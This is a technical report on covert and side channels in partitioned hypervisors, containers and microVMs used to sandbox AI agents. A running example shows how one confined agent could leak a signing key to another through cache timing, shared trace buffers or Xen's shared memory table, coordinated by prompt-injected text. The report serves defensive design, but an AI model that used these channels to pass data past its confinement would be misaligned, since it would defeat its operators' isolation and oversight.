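# Sandboxing AI agents against covert channels in partitioned computing systems

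## What a covert channel is and why isolation leaves some open

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files and call network services. Operators usually put agents in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, networks and devices the agent's programs can reach. Giving each sandbox its own server is expensive, so operators divide one machine into *partitions*. Each partition has a share of the processors, memory and devices, and runs its own operating system as if it were a separate computer. The *hypervisor*, a layer of software or firmware underneath, creates the partitions and enforces the boundaries between them.

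Partitioning is meant to let programs share hardware without sharing data. A *covert channel* lets a program in one partition violate policy by passing information to a program in another through something not designed for communication, such as the amount of free disk space or the time a memory access takes. Computer scientists worked out most of the concepts in the 1970s and 1980s for large machines whose users held different security clearances, and most of them apply to AI agents with little change.

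### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who wants to run somebody else's program on private data. The customer can already stop the program from reading anything beyond its inputs, but the program may still pass those inputs to its owner. If the program computes badly, its wrong answers are evidence of the fault, but a leak generally leaves no sign. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem. He wanted a solution that would stop any program from leaking, even if it also stopped some programs from working.

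Some of the escape routes Lampson listed are obvious, such as writing to a file in the directory of the program's owner or sending the owner a message. Others are less obvious. If the owner receives a bill for the program's services, the program can encode data in the amount. If the system stops one program from writing a file while another is reading it, the program can send a signal by opening and closing a file, and the owner can detect it by testing whether the file is in use. A program can also vary how heavily it uses the processor or the disk, and another program running at the same time can detect the slowdown. This last channel is noisy, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code gets the message through however small the effect on the system, provided the effect is not zero.

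Lampson wrote that forbidding a confined program to call any other program would be enough, but he thought this rule quite impractical. Every program depends on the operating system for input, output, memory and processor time, and both the file switch and the slowdown work through those services. The operating system therefore has to be trusted, and its designers have to find and block every channel. For channels like the bill and the slowdown, Lampson proposed that the customer, not the program, should determine what goes into them. The operating system would hold the program to that, if necessary by slowing it or by generating pointless disk traffic. A customer willing to accept some leakage could settle for a limit on its rate.

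Steven Lipner commented on Lampson's note in 1975. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, he concluded that designers could close most of Lampson's paths with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the ones that work through system load would reduce performance unreasonably. To close those, each program would have to see a clock that depended only on its own activity, and Lipner doubted that this was possible because users also have a sense of time from outside the system.

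### Permitted, covert and side channels

In 1973, Lampson used "covert" only for effects such as system load, and put files and locks in a separate class. Later writers use the term more broadly, as does this report.

A *permitted channel* is a path that the policy allows, such as e-mail from a program that has permission to send it. It can still carry information that the policy forbids. Millen's *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* gives the standard example of a message hidden in the two lowest-order bits of each pixel in a picture, where no viewer would notice the change. Millen calls this information hiding. Because the path has to stay open, the defence is to inspect or restrict what passes along it.

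A covert channel carries information through something that people don't normally regard as a container for data. For example, someone who tries to open a shared document and sees a notice that a colleague is editing it has received one bit through a file lock. If the colleague opens and closes the document in a pattern the two have agreed on, the lock becomes a covert channel.

In a *storage channel*, the sender changes a stored value or state that the receiver can read or infer. *Covert Channel Analysis* (Loepere, 1984), a bulletin for developers of the Multics operating system, describes two programs that share a disk. The sender either takes the last free block or leaves it. The receiver then requests a block and learns what the sender did from whether the request succeeds.

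In a *timing channel*, the sender changes how long something takes and the receiver measures it. Loepere's example is paging, in which the system fetches a piece of a program's memory from disk when the program needs it. A sender that causes heavy paging slows other programs' fetches.

Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, a handbook for the US government's computer security evaluations, sees no fundamental distinction in theory between storage and timing channels and keeps the terms only for consistency with the evaluation criteria. The same shared variable can serve as either, depending on whether the two programs synchronize by setting flags or by reading a clock. The distinction is still useful in practice, because making the clocks in a partition less precise hampers a timing channel but doesn't stop programs from signaling through disk-full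 errors.

A *side channel* leaks information through the same kinds of effect, but the victim does not intend to send it. *Isonomy* (2026) studies one in services that run language models. Such a service often stores its intermediate results for the opening of a prompt and reuses them when another request begins with the same words. Reuse makes the first piece of the reply arrive sooner, so a stranger who submits a guess at the opening can tell from the delay whether someone else has recently used it. If that other user cooperates, the same cache becomes a covert channel, which is usually harder to defend against because a willing sender can repeat and exaggerate its signal.

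### Three conditions, and a way to keep in step

In 1983 Kemmerer, in *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology*, set out minimum criteria for a channel. Three of them are about the resource:

1. The sender and the receiver both have access to the same attribute of a shared resource.
2. The sender can make that attribute change or, in a timing channel, can change how long the receiver takes to detect a change in it.
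3. The receiver can detect the difference.

A covert channel through a shared resource requires both programs to have access to the same attribute of it. If one program can see only whether a file is locked and another can see only its size, they have no channel through that file even though they share it. UC Davis' *ECS 235B, Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (2026) still teaches as a starting point that how programs share a resource controls which can send and which can receive.

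Kemmerer adds that the two programs need some way to start and to keep their signals in order, and that a timing channel also needs a time reference such as a clock. An analyst has to imagine how two programs might synchronize, and can get it wrong. The three conditions on the resource can be checked more mechanically. If one of them fails, the analyst can rule out the attribute without guessing how the programs might synchronize. On Loepere's disk, for instance, each program could have a fixed allowance, with the allowances adding up to no more than the whole disk. One program filling its share would then not affect the other's requests, so the third condition would fail.

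Processor time is less obliging. Kemmerer observes that whenever programs share a processor they share an attribute, its response time.

### Why access control does not catch it

Access control decides which programs may read or write which objects. Loepere explains that on a machine that handles secrets, the system labels each file, tape and communication line, and refuses access to programs without sufficient clearance. The disk example passes all of these checks. The sender is allowed to take a block, the receiver is allowed to ask for one, and neither program touches the other's data. The bit travels in the count of free blocks, which has no label because nobody thought of it as data.

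As a young researcher, Millen proved that an experimental operating-system kernel satisfied the Bell-LaPadula model, a formal policy under which programs cannot read data above their clearance or write data below it. The kernel's designer then explained how a high-level program could signal to a lower-level one by using up the disk quota. The proof was sound within the model, but access-control models like Bell-LaPadula do not represent such paths.

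An ordinary operating system convention can create a covert channel. Gligor describes a secret directory that sits inside a less secret one. In Unix, the command to remove a directory fails if the directory contains anything. A program with high clearance can therefore send each bit by creating or deleting a file in the secret directory, and a program with low clearance can read the bit by trying to remove that directory. Multics removed full directories along with their contents, so it did not have this channel. Unix could have done the same, but that would have broken programs that rely on the command failing.

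According to Gligor, as long as programs share processors, memory, the connections between them, or input and output devices, covert channels will appear under any specification of the trusted software. This is the main reason isolation leaves some channels open. Partitioning removes much of the sharing between programs, but some remains because operators partition a machine in order to share its hardware.

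Stronger memory isolation still leaves some covert channels open. In *Airlock*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) run an agent inside a *confidential VM*, a virtual machine whose memory and processor state the hardware protects even from the host and the hypervisor. A second confidential VM checks all the agent's file and network requests. They note that an agent colluding with the host could still encode data in the values or timing of its accesses to emulated device registers, or use contention for shared hardware, and they do not claim to eliminate every timing and covert channel.

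### The two-agent example

The rest of the analysis uses a hypothetical company that runs two agents on one server, each in its own partition. Agent A works on a private code repository that contains a 256-bit signing key, the secret number the company uses to prove that its software releases are genuine. Agent B researches documentation and fetches web pages through a proxy, an intermediary that checks each request. Both agents call the same model server, which runs the language model behind them. A has no other network access. The policy is that no information may flow from A to B.

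Even if the company has configured everything correctly, so that B cannot read A's memory or files and neither agent can address a message to the other, the three conditions for a covert channel can still hold. If the partitions share a path to memory, A can load it heavily or leave it idle, and B can tell which by timing a fixed piece of its own work. If the model server reuses stored results across customers, a prompt from A may change how fast B gets a reply.

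The complete leak would take two steps. The key would cross from A to B by a covert channel, then leave the company by a permitted one, perhaps inside the address of a web page that the proxy allows. A strict proxy makes the second step harder but has no effect on the first. The covert channel does not need to be fast. The key is 64 hexadecimal characters, or 256 bits, so even at one bit per second, the rate Millen uses to make the same point about encryption keys, it would cross in under five minutes.

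### What an agent changes in the old picture

The classic sender was a Trojan horse, a useful program in which the author had hidden code to steal data from whoever ran it. In Loepere's account, a user with high clearance runs the program, which reads classified files and signals their contents when otherwise idle, while the author runs a second program at low clearance to receive the signal. Millen acknowledged that this is awkward to carry out. Someone has to plant the program, which then has to find the sensitive data, encode it, and send for a long time while a receiver is running, all without being detected.

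Agents make several of these steps easier. A site can examine a planted program before anyone runs it, but an agent writes and runs new programs as part of its ordinary work, so there is nothing to examine until it has written them. Agent A also doesn't have to search for the sensitive data, because its task already gives it access to the repository. *Sandlock* (2026), a design for confining agents' code on Linux, accordingly assumes that the confined process may run code influenced by an attacker, including package scripts and model-generated commands. It also places side channels out of scope, which is reasonable for a lightweight tool but means it can't be cited as an answer to the two-agent example.

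Attackers can also direct agents through prompt injection, placing instructions in a document or web page that the model follows as if they came from its user. *Isonomy* notes that because agents send requests to shared model servers without human review, injected text can make an agent probe other customers' requests while it handles private data. In the two-agent example, a comment in third-party code could instruct A, and a web page could instruct B. The attacker could use these two texts to supply the encoding and schedule that Kemmerer's sender and receiver must agree on before they start, and would not have to log in to the server.

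An operator may start many copies of an agent at once, so a sender and a receiver can easily be running at the same moment, and several pairs can send in parallel. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents found a way to exchange messages. They did so through a shared package service, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains. Each additional busy program also adds noise to a timing channel, which lowers its rate, but Lampson's remark about coding still applies to the remaining signal.

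This analysis doesn't depend on what an agent intends. Lampson wanted to confine an arbitrary program. Abdollahi and colleagues treat the agent as potentially malicious, whether an adversary controls it from the outset or gains control later through untrusted inputs, tools or the model's own behaviour. Their threat model also lets the adversary take over the operating system around the agent. In the two-agent example, the analysis has to identify what any code in A's partition could alter and any code in B's could observe, whether that code comes from an attacker's web page, a flaw in training or an honest mistake. Intentions don't affect whether a channel exists, but they do affect how likely someone is to use it, and therefore how much it is worth spending to close it.

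In the example's threat model, the adversary controls all the software in both partitions, including both operating systems, but the hardware, the firmware, the hypervisor, the proxy and the model server's software work as designed. Together, these components form the *trusted computing base*, everything that must work correctly for the isolation to hold. An agent that breaks out through a hypervisor bug doesn't need a covert channel, so closing every covert channel would not stop it.

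## Dividing a machine into partitions and routing their input and output

A covert channel needs a resource that both partitions can reach, so the builder of a sandbox first has to decide what the partitions will share. The builder can dedicate a processor, a block of memory or a device to one partition, or let several partitions use it. If partitions share a device, the builder also has to decide which component carries their requests to it. That component handles traffic from all of them, so it becomes part of the trusted computing base.

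Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, proposed that designers think of a secure system as a distributed one. Its security comes partly from the physical separation of its components and partly from trusted functions inside some of them that control what passes between the rest. A *separation kernel* is a small program that reproduces this arrangement on one machine. Each partition should behave as if it had a computer to itself, and the designers must show that information moves between partitions only along the connections they provided. In the two-agent example, the kernel would imitate separate computers for A and B with no cable between them.

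*Security and Performance Trade-Offs in I/O Operations for Virtual Machine Monitors* (Karger and Safford, 2008) sorts hypervisors by how they treat device drivers, the programs that operate particular devices. In a *pure isolation* hypervisor, each partition has its own devices and runs its own drivers. The hypervisor can then be small, and nobody has to trust the drivers. In a *sharing* hypervisor, several partitions use one device, and its driver has to run in the hypervisor or in a privileged partition. Either way, the driver has to be trusted, because it could leak data from one partition to another.

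Pure isolation requires more hardware, since every partition must have its own disk and network connection. It also leaves partitions no approved way to exchange data, so a builder who needs one has to add a guard partition that passes some messages and blocks others, as the proxy in the two-agent example does for B's web requests. Karger and Safford warn that guards require extra switches between partitions and are hard to evaluate, particularly when different contractors build the hypervisor and the guard.

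### How PR/SM runs a partition

PR/SM (Processor Resource/Systems Manager) is the firmware that divides IBM's z17 mainframes and LinuxONE 5 servers into logical partitions. Karger and Safford classify it as a pure isolation hypervisor, although an administrator can configure it to share processors and devices. IBM (2025) describes the design in its *security target*, where a vendor states what a product protects and against which threats.

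The administrator first prepares a dataset that lists the machine's I/O resources and the partitions that may use them. When the administrator activates a partition, PR/SM reads the partition's description and tries to build it from those resources. The partition's operating system, which might be z/OS or Linux, runs unmodified on *logical processors*. PR/SM runs these on the physical processors as follows:

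1. PR/SM sets up a *state description* for each logical processor. This is a control block that holds the parameters under which the logical processor will run, along with its saved state.
2. To run a logical processor, PR/SM executes an instruction called SIE (start interpretive execution), which loads the state description into a physical processor.
3. The physical processor now executes the partition's own instructions directly. It allows access only to the memory ranges that came with the SIE instruction. The partition's operating system can use privileged instructions, but the memory limits apply to those too.
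4. When an event occurs that the processor cannot handle in this mode, it leaves the mode and returns control to PR/SM.
5. The hardware has kept the state description up to date, so PR/SM can later resume the logical processor where it stopped. In the meantime it can dispatch another one, possibly from a different partition.

A partition may run a hypervisor that issues its own SIE instruction. The second SIE can only specify memory within the limits of the first, so nesting does not give a partition access to more memory.

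A physical processor runs at most one logical processor at a time, but partitions may take turns using it. When they do, PR/SM restores the incoming partition's control registers, general registers and program status word, overwriting the previous partition's values. An administrator can prevent this sharing by dedicating physical processors to a partition.

Restoring registers protects the values in them, but a processor also contains caches, small fast memories that hold copies of recently used data. *How does PowerVM provide security between different LPARs* (Heyrman, 2020) explains that the caches keep their contents when PowerVM, the hypervisor on IBM's Power servers, switches from one partition to another. The hardware looks up cached data by physical address, and the hypervisor controls which physical addresses each partition can use, so the new partition cannot read the previous one's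 data. Leaving the data in place also saves the previous partition from reloading it on its next turn. The argument is sound for reading data, but it doesn't cover timing, because the new partition's own accesses may be faster or slower depending on how much of the cache the previous partition filled.

The schedule can also carry information. In event-driven dispatching, a partition that runs out of work gives up the processor, so another may get its turn sooner. PR/SM can instead share out processor time in fixed proportions, and can prevent a partition from releasing time it doesn't need. IBM offers these settings to stop one partition from starving the others. They should also make it harder for A to signal by going idle, but they leave processors unused.

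PR/SM gives each partition a contiguous block of physical memory as large as the memory the partition sees. It does not move or page this block, so Loepere's paging channel has no equivalent at this level. An operating system may still page within its own partition, but this reveals nothing to a neighbour unless the two partitions share the disk or the path to it.

Memory can move between partitions while the machine is running, unless the administrator disables this. PR/SM clears the memory before the new partition receives it, so B can't find A's old data. It also resets unshared I/O paths and their attached devices before giving them to a partition. But if both partitions can claim the same spare block of memory, they have a covert channel like Loepere's disk channel, and fixed allocations close it in the same way.

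### Five controls on what a partition can manage

A partition can also reach the machine's management functions if the administrator allows it. IBM describes five controls over this access. The last column of the table applies each control to the two-agent example, assuming the administrator has left that control at a permissive setting.

| Control | What it governs | What A and B could do |
|---|---|---|
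| Logical partition isolation | Whether a partition keeps its unshared, reconfigurable I/O paths when it takes them offline | A takes a path offline, and B detects that it has become available |
| I/O configuration control authority | Reading and writing stored I/O configurations, and changing the active one | A writes data into a stored configuration, and B reads it |
| BCPii permissions (Base Control Program internal interface) | Sending management commands to another partition's configuration, and accepting them | A sends a command that changes B's configuration |
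| Global performance data control authority | Viewing the processor and I/O activity of every partition | A varies its load, and B reads the figures |
| Cross-partition authority | Resetting or deactivating other partitions | A resets B, and B notices the restart |

These controls close some channels completely. For instance, without global performance data authority, B sees processor figures only for itself. B can still infer the load by timing its own work, but that is noisier and slower than reading A's figures from a report. In the configuration certified by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), no partition may send or receive BCPii commands.

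Before activating the partition, a reviewer can also check the setting that determines whether B has authority to view performance data, and can compare it with the security log afterwards. There is no equivalent setting to check for contention over a memory path.

### Carrying requests to devices

On IBM mainframes, a *channel* is a special-purpose computer that moves data between memory and devices, and is unrelated to covert channels. An operating system writes a channel program, which can contain many operations, and starts it with one privileged instruction. In a virtual machine, that instruction hands control to the hypervisor, which rewrites the program to refer only to devices and memory that the virtual machine may use. According to Karger and Safford, this keeps the hypervisor small, because one mechanism covers disks, networks and every other device attached to a channel, and the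 hypervisor can approve a whole series of operations with a single check. They say the method contributed to PR/SM's earlier security certification.

Checking a channel program at the start fails if the program can change itself afterwards. Early hypervisors banned self-modifying channel programs for this reason, until PR/SM introduced hardware that checks addresses during the transfer. Even a perfect address check does not prevent contention. If the administrator puts A's disk and B's disk on the same path or control unit, one partition's transfers can delay the other's. PR/SM can prevent partitions from sharing any path, control unit or device, but the administrator has to choose that configuration and buy enough hardware for it.

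#### Translating device addresses

Many devices read and write memory without going through the processor. A partition that controls such a device could use it to copy a neighbour's memory. To prevent this, hardware called an *I/O memory management unit* (IOMMU) checks each address the device uses against a table that only the hypervisor can change.

*LPAR for Power4 Security Target* (Kurth, 2003) describes an early version on IBM's pSeries servers. The administrator assigned expansion slots to partitions, and each slot had its own bridge, a chip that connected the slot to the rest of the machine. The hypervisor programmed the bridge with a window of addresses that the card in the slot could use. The window corresponded to a range of entries in a translation table, and each entry mapped one 4-kilobyte page of memory. A table could hold about a million entries, enough to cover 4 gigabytes.

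On PowerVM, Heyrman adds, the hypervisor checks that both the device and the memory buffer in every I/O request belong to the partition making the request. The z17 hardware similarly lets a partition use only the I/O resources that the configuration assigns to it, and lets an I/O resource access only the memory of a partition to which it is assigned.

These tables protect the contents of memory, but the transfers still travel over shared wiring. The evaluated version of the POWER4 design did not let partitions share processors, memory or slots, and the administrator had to shut down every partition to change an assignment. Even so, slots belonging to different partitions could connect to the same host bridge and use different ranges of one translation table. Kurth writes that partitions sharing a bridge could not occupy the bus indefinitely. That limit protects B from starvation, but B's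 waiting time can still depend on what A is doing, so A can send B a bit by changing the delay within that limit.

#### Virtual devices served by the host

A *paravirtual* device exists only in software, and the partition's operating system uses a driver written for such a device. *Virtio* is the common standard for these devices on Linux-based hypervisors. The driver places requests in a queue in memory that the partition shares with the host, then notifies the host. A program or kernel component on the host takes each request from the queue, performs the real disk or network operation, and marks the request as complete. Passing batches of requests through a few simple structures is faster than imitating the registers of a physical disk controller in software.

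The host receives the partition's requests and controls when they complete. Two partitions with separate queues may still share the host's disk cache, scheduler, network code and physical device. If the host stores both virtual disks as files that grow on a single volume, the partitions also share its free space. The partitions would appear to have separate disks, but Loepere's disk channel would exist one layer below them.

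Virtio is usually paired with KVM, which turns a Linux kernel into a hypervisor. Karger and Safford point out that the trusted software is then similar in size to a guest operating system. This weakens the original argument for using a hypervisor as a security boundary, which was that it could be much smaller and simpler than an operating system and so contain fewer errors.

#### A partition that performs I/O for the others

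Other hypervisors keep their own code small by moving the drivers into a *service partition*. Xen's is called Dom0, and PowerVM's is called the Virtual I/O Server. Ordinary partitions send their I/O requests to the service partition, which controls the real devices. This lets developers reuse the drivers of an existing operating system, such as Linux or IBM's AIX, and support a wide range of hardware quickly.

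This design makes the hypervisor look smaller without shrinking the trusted computing base. Karger and Safford argue that the service partition, which contains a whole operating system, is effectively part of the hypervisor. Some designers reply that the service partition runs with fewer privileges than the hypervisor. That protects the hypervisor from a faulty driver, but not the other partitions from each other, because the driver still handles requests from all of them. Encrypting data before it leaves a partition helps only partly, since the service partition can still observe when each partition sends data, how much it sends, and which part of the disk the data goes to.

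The extra layer also slows I/O. Karger and Safford counted the switches between software layers in one asynchronous I/O operation. There are 5 when an operating system runs directly on the hardware, 8 when the drivers are inside the hypervisor, 11 with a service partition, and 16 in what was then Xen's slowest arrangement. In measurements they cite from 2005 to 2007, I/O was two to ten times slower with Dom0 than without it. Hardware and software have changed a great deal since then, so these ratios should not guide a purchase today. But the structure is the same, and each additional layer that serves both A and B is another place where one may be able to delay the other.

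A vendor can at least submit the service partition for evaluation along with the hypervisor. *Common Criteria POWER9 Power10* (Ganti, 2022) reports that PowerVM's certification covered both, and that the threats it addressed included one partition establishing a communication channel with another. Ganti's example is data passing over a virtual network connection between two partitions that the administrator has not configured to communicate. A test for this access control failure would not detect two partitions signalling through the service partition's disk queue.

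#### Assigning a device directly

With *direct assignment*, the hypervisor gives a whole device to one partition, whose own driver operates it. The IOMMU lets the device access only that partition's memory. No other partition uses the driver or the queue, so the channels through them disappear. The partition also avoids most of the extra switches.

The device still shares buses, bridges and the path to memory with the rest of the machine. It may also share equipment outside the machine, such as a network switch or a storage server. Some devices can appear as several smaller ones, so a builder can assign one to each partition. The partitions then have separate drivers but share the device's internal processors, memory and link, and the hypervisor can no longer observe the traffic. If the hypervisor later moves a device to a new partition, something has to clear the device's own memory and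 settings. PR/SM sends a reset signal for this purpose, which works if the device responds by erasing everything that matters.

In the two-agent example, direct assignment suits A's disk. It is less effective for the connection to the model server, because both agents need one. Giving each agent a dedicated network card would separate their requests inside the machine, but the requests would still share the switch or the model server. To remove that sharing, the company would need to give A its own model server.

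### Containers, microVMs and partitions compared

Most agent sandboxes use containers or microVMs, which start faster and cost less than logical partitions on a mainframe. All three can be compared by how much software the two agents share.

A *container* is a group of programs to which the operating system gives a restricted view of the machine. The programs may see their own files, processes and network addresses, but all containers on the machine use the same kernel, the core of the operating system. Sandlock, the tool for confining agents' code on Linux, also relies on a shared kernel. The kernel keeps a lot of state for these programs, including caches of recently used files, tables of limited size, and locks that one program holds while another waits. Any part of this state that A can change and B can detect is a possible channel.

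A *microVM*, such as one run by Amazon's Firecracker, has its own kernel and a handful of virtual devices, often virtio ones. A lock inside A's kernel is therefore no longer visible to B. Having few devices also leaves less device code to exploit and less device state in which to hide a signal. The microVM still depends on a host, commonly a Linux kernel with KVM, to schedule its processors, supply its memory, and carry its I/O.

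| Arrangement | What each agent has to itself | Software that A and B share | Usual route for I/O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Its programs and a restricted view of the system | The whole operating-system kernel | Calls to the shared kernel |
| MicroVM | Its own kernel and a few virtual devices | The hypervisor and usually a host kernel | Paravirtual devices served by the host |
| Virtual machine with a service partition | Its own kernel and virtual devices | The hypervisor and the service partition's operating system | Requests to the service partition |
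| Logical partition with its own devices | Its own kernel, memory block and devices | The partitioning firmware | Its own drivers, with hardware checking addresses |
| Separation kernel | A fixed share of the machine | A small kernel | Only the connections in the configuration |

The order of the rows is approximate. A service partition can contain as much code as the host of a microVM, and a carefully configured microVM host may offer fewer channels than a carelessly configured mainframe. The systems in lower rows have fewer shared tables, queues and counters for an analyst to examine, but some remain, since even small firmware keeps some state for all partitions, such as a trace buffer of recent events.

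The type of partition does not by itself determine how much hardware is shared. Two containers on different processor chips may interfere with each other less than two logical partitions that take turns on one processor. In a pure isolation hypervisor, Karger and Safford expect most of the difficult timing and allocation problems to go away because the partitions share no devices, but they still list attacks through processor caches and branch predictors as serious threats. (A branch predictor is the part of a processor that guesses which instructions a program will execute next, based on what has run before.) A formal proof about a separation kernel may not rule out these attacks either, because such proofs usually cover the values that a partition can read but not how long it takes to read them.

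A builder therefore has two decisions. Choosing between containers, microVMs and partitions mainly determines which software A and B share, while placing them on processors, memory and devices determines which hardware they share. If the company switched from containers to microVMs without changing the placement, its two agents could still time the same caches.

### What the German certificate covers

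On 28 January 2026, BSI issued a five-year certificate for IBM's PR/SM on the z17 and LinuxONE 5 (*PR/SM for IBM z17 and IBM LinuxONE 5 Systems*, 2026). atsec information security evaluated the product under the Common Criteria, an international standard under which an independent laboratory checks a product against its security target.

The certificate is at EAL5 augmented. Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs) run from 1 to 7 and measure how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, not how many security features it has. The augmentation adds four stricter requirements, including AVA_VAN.5, the standard's most demanding level of vulnerability analysis. IBM says its customers need this much assurance because they want partitions to provide "the same isolation as air-gapped systems", meaning computers with no connection between them.

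IBM claims that when an administrator configures PR/SM securely, the result is "total separation" of the partitions, which prevents any partition from gaining knowledge of another's operation. BSI repeats this claim in its description of the architecture. The security target also contains a rule called isolation of effect, under which other partitions should perceive no effects from an isolated partition's operations. Taken literally, these statements rule out all covert channels, including timing channels.

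The rest of the security target supports a narrower reading. In its general discussion of the threat environment, IBM says that a partition may obtain another's data directly, or indirectly through a covert channel. It then lists eight threats that PR/SM counters, such as reading another partition's storage, using BCPii without permission, and finding old data in reallocated resources, but does not mention covert channels in any of them. The isolation rules cover reading and writing memory, I/O and processors, but not the time that an operation takes. IBM also selected none of the Common Criteria requirements for limiting, eliminating or monitoring illicit information flows.

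The certificate covers firmware and its documentation but not the z17 hardware, which IBM treats as part of the evaluated product's environment. The security target assumes that the processors enforce the memory limits in the SIE instruction and that the I/O hardware keeps devices within their assigned partitions. It requires a separate audit or accreditation to check these assumptions. The hardware also includes caches, memory controllers and branch predictors, and the security target sets no requirement for how they behave when partitions share them.

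BSI reports that IBM ran its security tests in August 2025, along with a program that feeds a partition long pseudo-random streams of instructions to expose errors in how PR/SM handles them. All the results matched expectations. The laboratory then repeated 71 per cent of IBM's tests on a z17, varied some of the steps and inputs, and found no failures. These tests covered access control, clearing of reused resources, logging and the other functions IBM claims.

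Penetration testing, in which an evaluator attacks the product, was much more limited. The laboratory identified one potential vulnerability, the misuse of an internal interface to reach another partition's memory. It examined the source code and concluded that the attack was not feasible. BSI states that the evaluator did not devise or conduct any penetration tests beyond this analysis. The report therefore describes no attempt to send data between two partitions through a cache, a memory path or the timing of an I/O operation.

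The short list supports only limited conclusions. AVA_VAN.5 requires a methodical search for vulnerabilities, but an evaluator who finds no plausible attack in the design has nothing further to try. The full evaluation report is also confidential. Earlier evaluators may have tested more, because this was a re-certification. It reused some results from 2024, when BSI certified PR/SM on the previous generation of hardware, and its main purpose was to check that those results still held on the new machines.

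The certificate supports the claim that B cannot read A's memory, so long as the hardware works as IBM assumes, and it supports the claims about cleared memory and management authorities. But it provides almost no evidence about hardware timing channels, including whether A can signal to B through a z17 cache. Ganti notes that products from many vendors held security certificates when researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, which let programs extract private data through side channels in processors.

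A company that ran the two-agent example on a z17 could use the certificate to reduce its work on access control and object reuse. It would still need to measure the hardware channels itself, on the processor model and with the partition placement it planned to use. Dedicated processors would keep A and B from taking turns on one processor, but processors in the same machine can still share outer caches and the path to memory, so the company would have to measure those too.

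## Storage channels that partition designs overlooked

A hypervisor keeps records of its own work, and those records can form a path between partitions that share no devices. *Method and apparatus to eliminate interpartition covert storage channel and partition analysis* (McIntosh and Ruzek, 2009) describes such a path in the firmware of IBM's partitioned servers, along with a fix. IBM applied for this patent, US 7,496,729, in May 2004 and received it in February 2009.

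### One trace buffer for every partition

When a partition's operating system needs something from the platform, it makes a *hypervisor call*, much as an ordinary program calls its operating system. IBM's hypervisor recorded each call's code path and critical data values in a trace buffer in its own memory. If a partition later failed, engineers could use these records to find out what had led to the error. McIntosh and Ruzek consider the trace critical for diagnosing failures in the field, so IBM could not simply remove it.

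The machine had one fixed-length buffer, which had to be large enough for the maximum number of partitions, 255 in the patent's example. Every partition's calls left records there, as did the component that starts and stops partitions. Each record included the number of the partition that made the call. The buffer was circular, so once it was full, new records replaced the oldest.

Any partition could request the trace, and the hypervisor would copy the entire buffer into that partition's memory. In the two-agent example, A could encode part of the signing key in the parameters of a hypervisor call, which the hypervisor would write into the buffer. B could then request the trace, pick out the records with A's partition number, and look for an agreed pattern. B could reply the same way, so the channel ran in both directions.

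This arrangement meets all three of Kemmerer's conditions, and B does not need a clock. Gligor points out that the receiver in a timing channel must sense each signal immediately or lose it, whereas a storage channel can hold its state. A's records stayed in the buffer until later ones replaced them, so B could read them after A had stopped running.

The circular design also removed the evidence, because ordinary calls from any partition gradually overwrote A's records. A could speed up the overwriting with a burst of harmless calls.

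McIntosh and Ruzek write that the channel worked at "very high data rates" but give no measurement. Suppose, for illustration, that A makes 10,000 calls per second and can choose 16 bytes in each record. Neither number comes from IBM. If B copies the buffer often enough to catch every record, the rate is 10,000 × 16 × 8 bits per second, or 1.28 Mbit/s. The 256-bit key would need two calls, and a 100-megabyte repository would take a little over ten minutes. At only 100 calls per second, the key would still take just 0.02 seconds.

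B could also use the buffer without A's cooperation. B could make each type of call itself and read the resulting records to learn what each type looked like, then recognise the same calls from other partitions and infer what those partitions were doing. The trace of the hypervisor's own operations could help an attacker plan an attack on another partition or crash the machine.

### What the filter closes and what it leaves open

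IBM's fix keeps the shared buffer and adds a filter to the routine that copies it out. When a partition requests the trace, the filter compares the caller's partition number with the one in each record. It copies only the records that match, up to the space the caller has available. The records already contained partition numbers, so the code change is small.

The *service partition*, which in this patent means a partition that the administrator authorises to do maintenance such as updating firmware, is exempt and still receives every record. McIntosh and Ruzek assume that it is secure because only the administrator can assign the role. That is reasonable if the partition runs only maintenance tools. But if the company gave an agent there the job of reading traces to diagnose crashes, A could send that agent the key through the original channel.

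McIntosh and Ruzek say the filter eliminates covert channels between partitions. It does stop A's chosen bytes from reaching B, but the partitions still share a circular buffer, and B may be able to learn something from how long its own records last. The patent does not discuss this possibility, which is inferred from the design, not tested.

If the buffer holds *N* records, each record that B creates disappears after *N* newer ones are added. If B's own calls produced *b* of those, other partitions and the hypervisor produced the remaining *N* − *b*. For example, if the buffer holds 10,000 records and one of B's disappears after B has added 1,000 more, B can conclude that the others produced 9,000. A could therefore signal to B by making many calls or few.

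This channel would be much slower than the original. If A sent one bit per pass through a 10,000-record buffer, at 10,000 records per second, the rate would be about one bit per second, which is still enough to leak the key. B might increase the rate by watching many of its records at once, but calls from other partitions would add noise.

Giving each partition its own fixed-size buffer would close this path, because only B's calls could then overwrite B's records. But the hypervisor would need more memory or have to keep a shorter history for each partition. Dividing the existing buffer equally among 255 partitions would leave each with less than half a per cent of it, even if most of the others were idle. Engineers would also lose the single sequence that shows the order of calls across partitions. The hypervisor could restore that order by numbering all records from one shared counter,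 but it would have to remove the numbers before returning records to an ordinary partition. Otherwise, the gaps between the numbers on B's records would again reveal how many calls the others had made.

### A channel that Xen's developers knew about

Xen had a similar channel in its memory management. Most hypervisors hide the real location of a guest's memory from the guest. The Xen wiki's *X86 Paravirtualised Memory Management* explains that Xen's paravirtual guests run modified operating systems that know where their memory really is and use those addresses to set up their own page tables. All guests shared a machine-to-physical table, which translated real memory addresses back into the addresses a guest used internally. Each guest could read the whole table and use a hypervisor call to change the entries for its own memory.

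*PoC of Covert Channel* (Salaün, 2008) announced a program that used this table to pass data between guests. The sender wrote a tag and its data in place of addresses, and the receiver looked for the tag. Each needed control of its guest's kernel, which the adversary in the two-agent example has. The transfer bypassed Xen's policy checks. Salaün's journal article, *Practical overview of a Xen covert channel* (2010), reports experiments in which the program transferred data stealthily between virtual machines.

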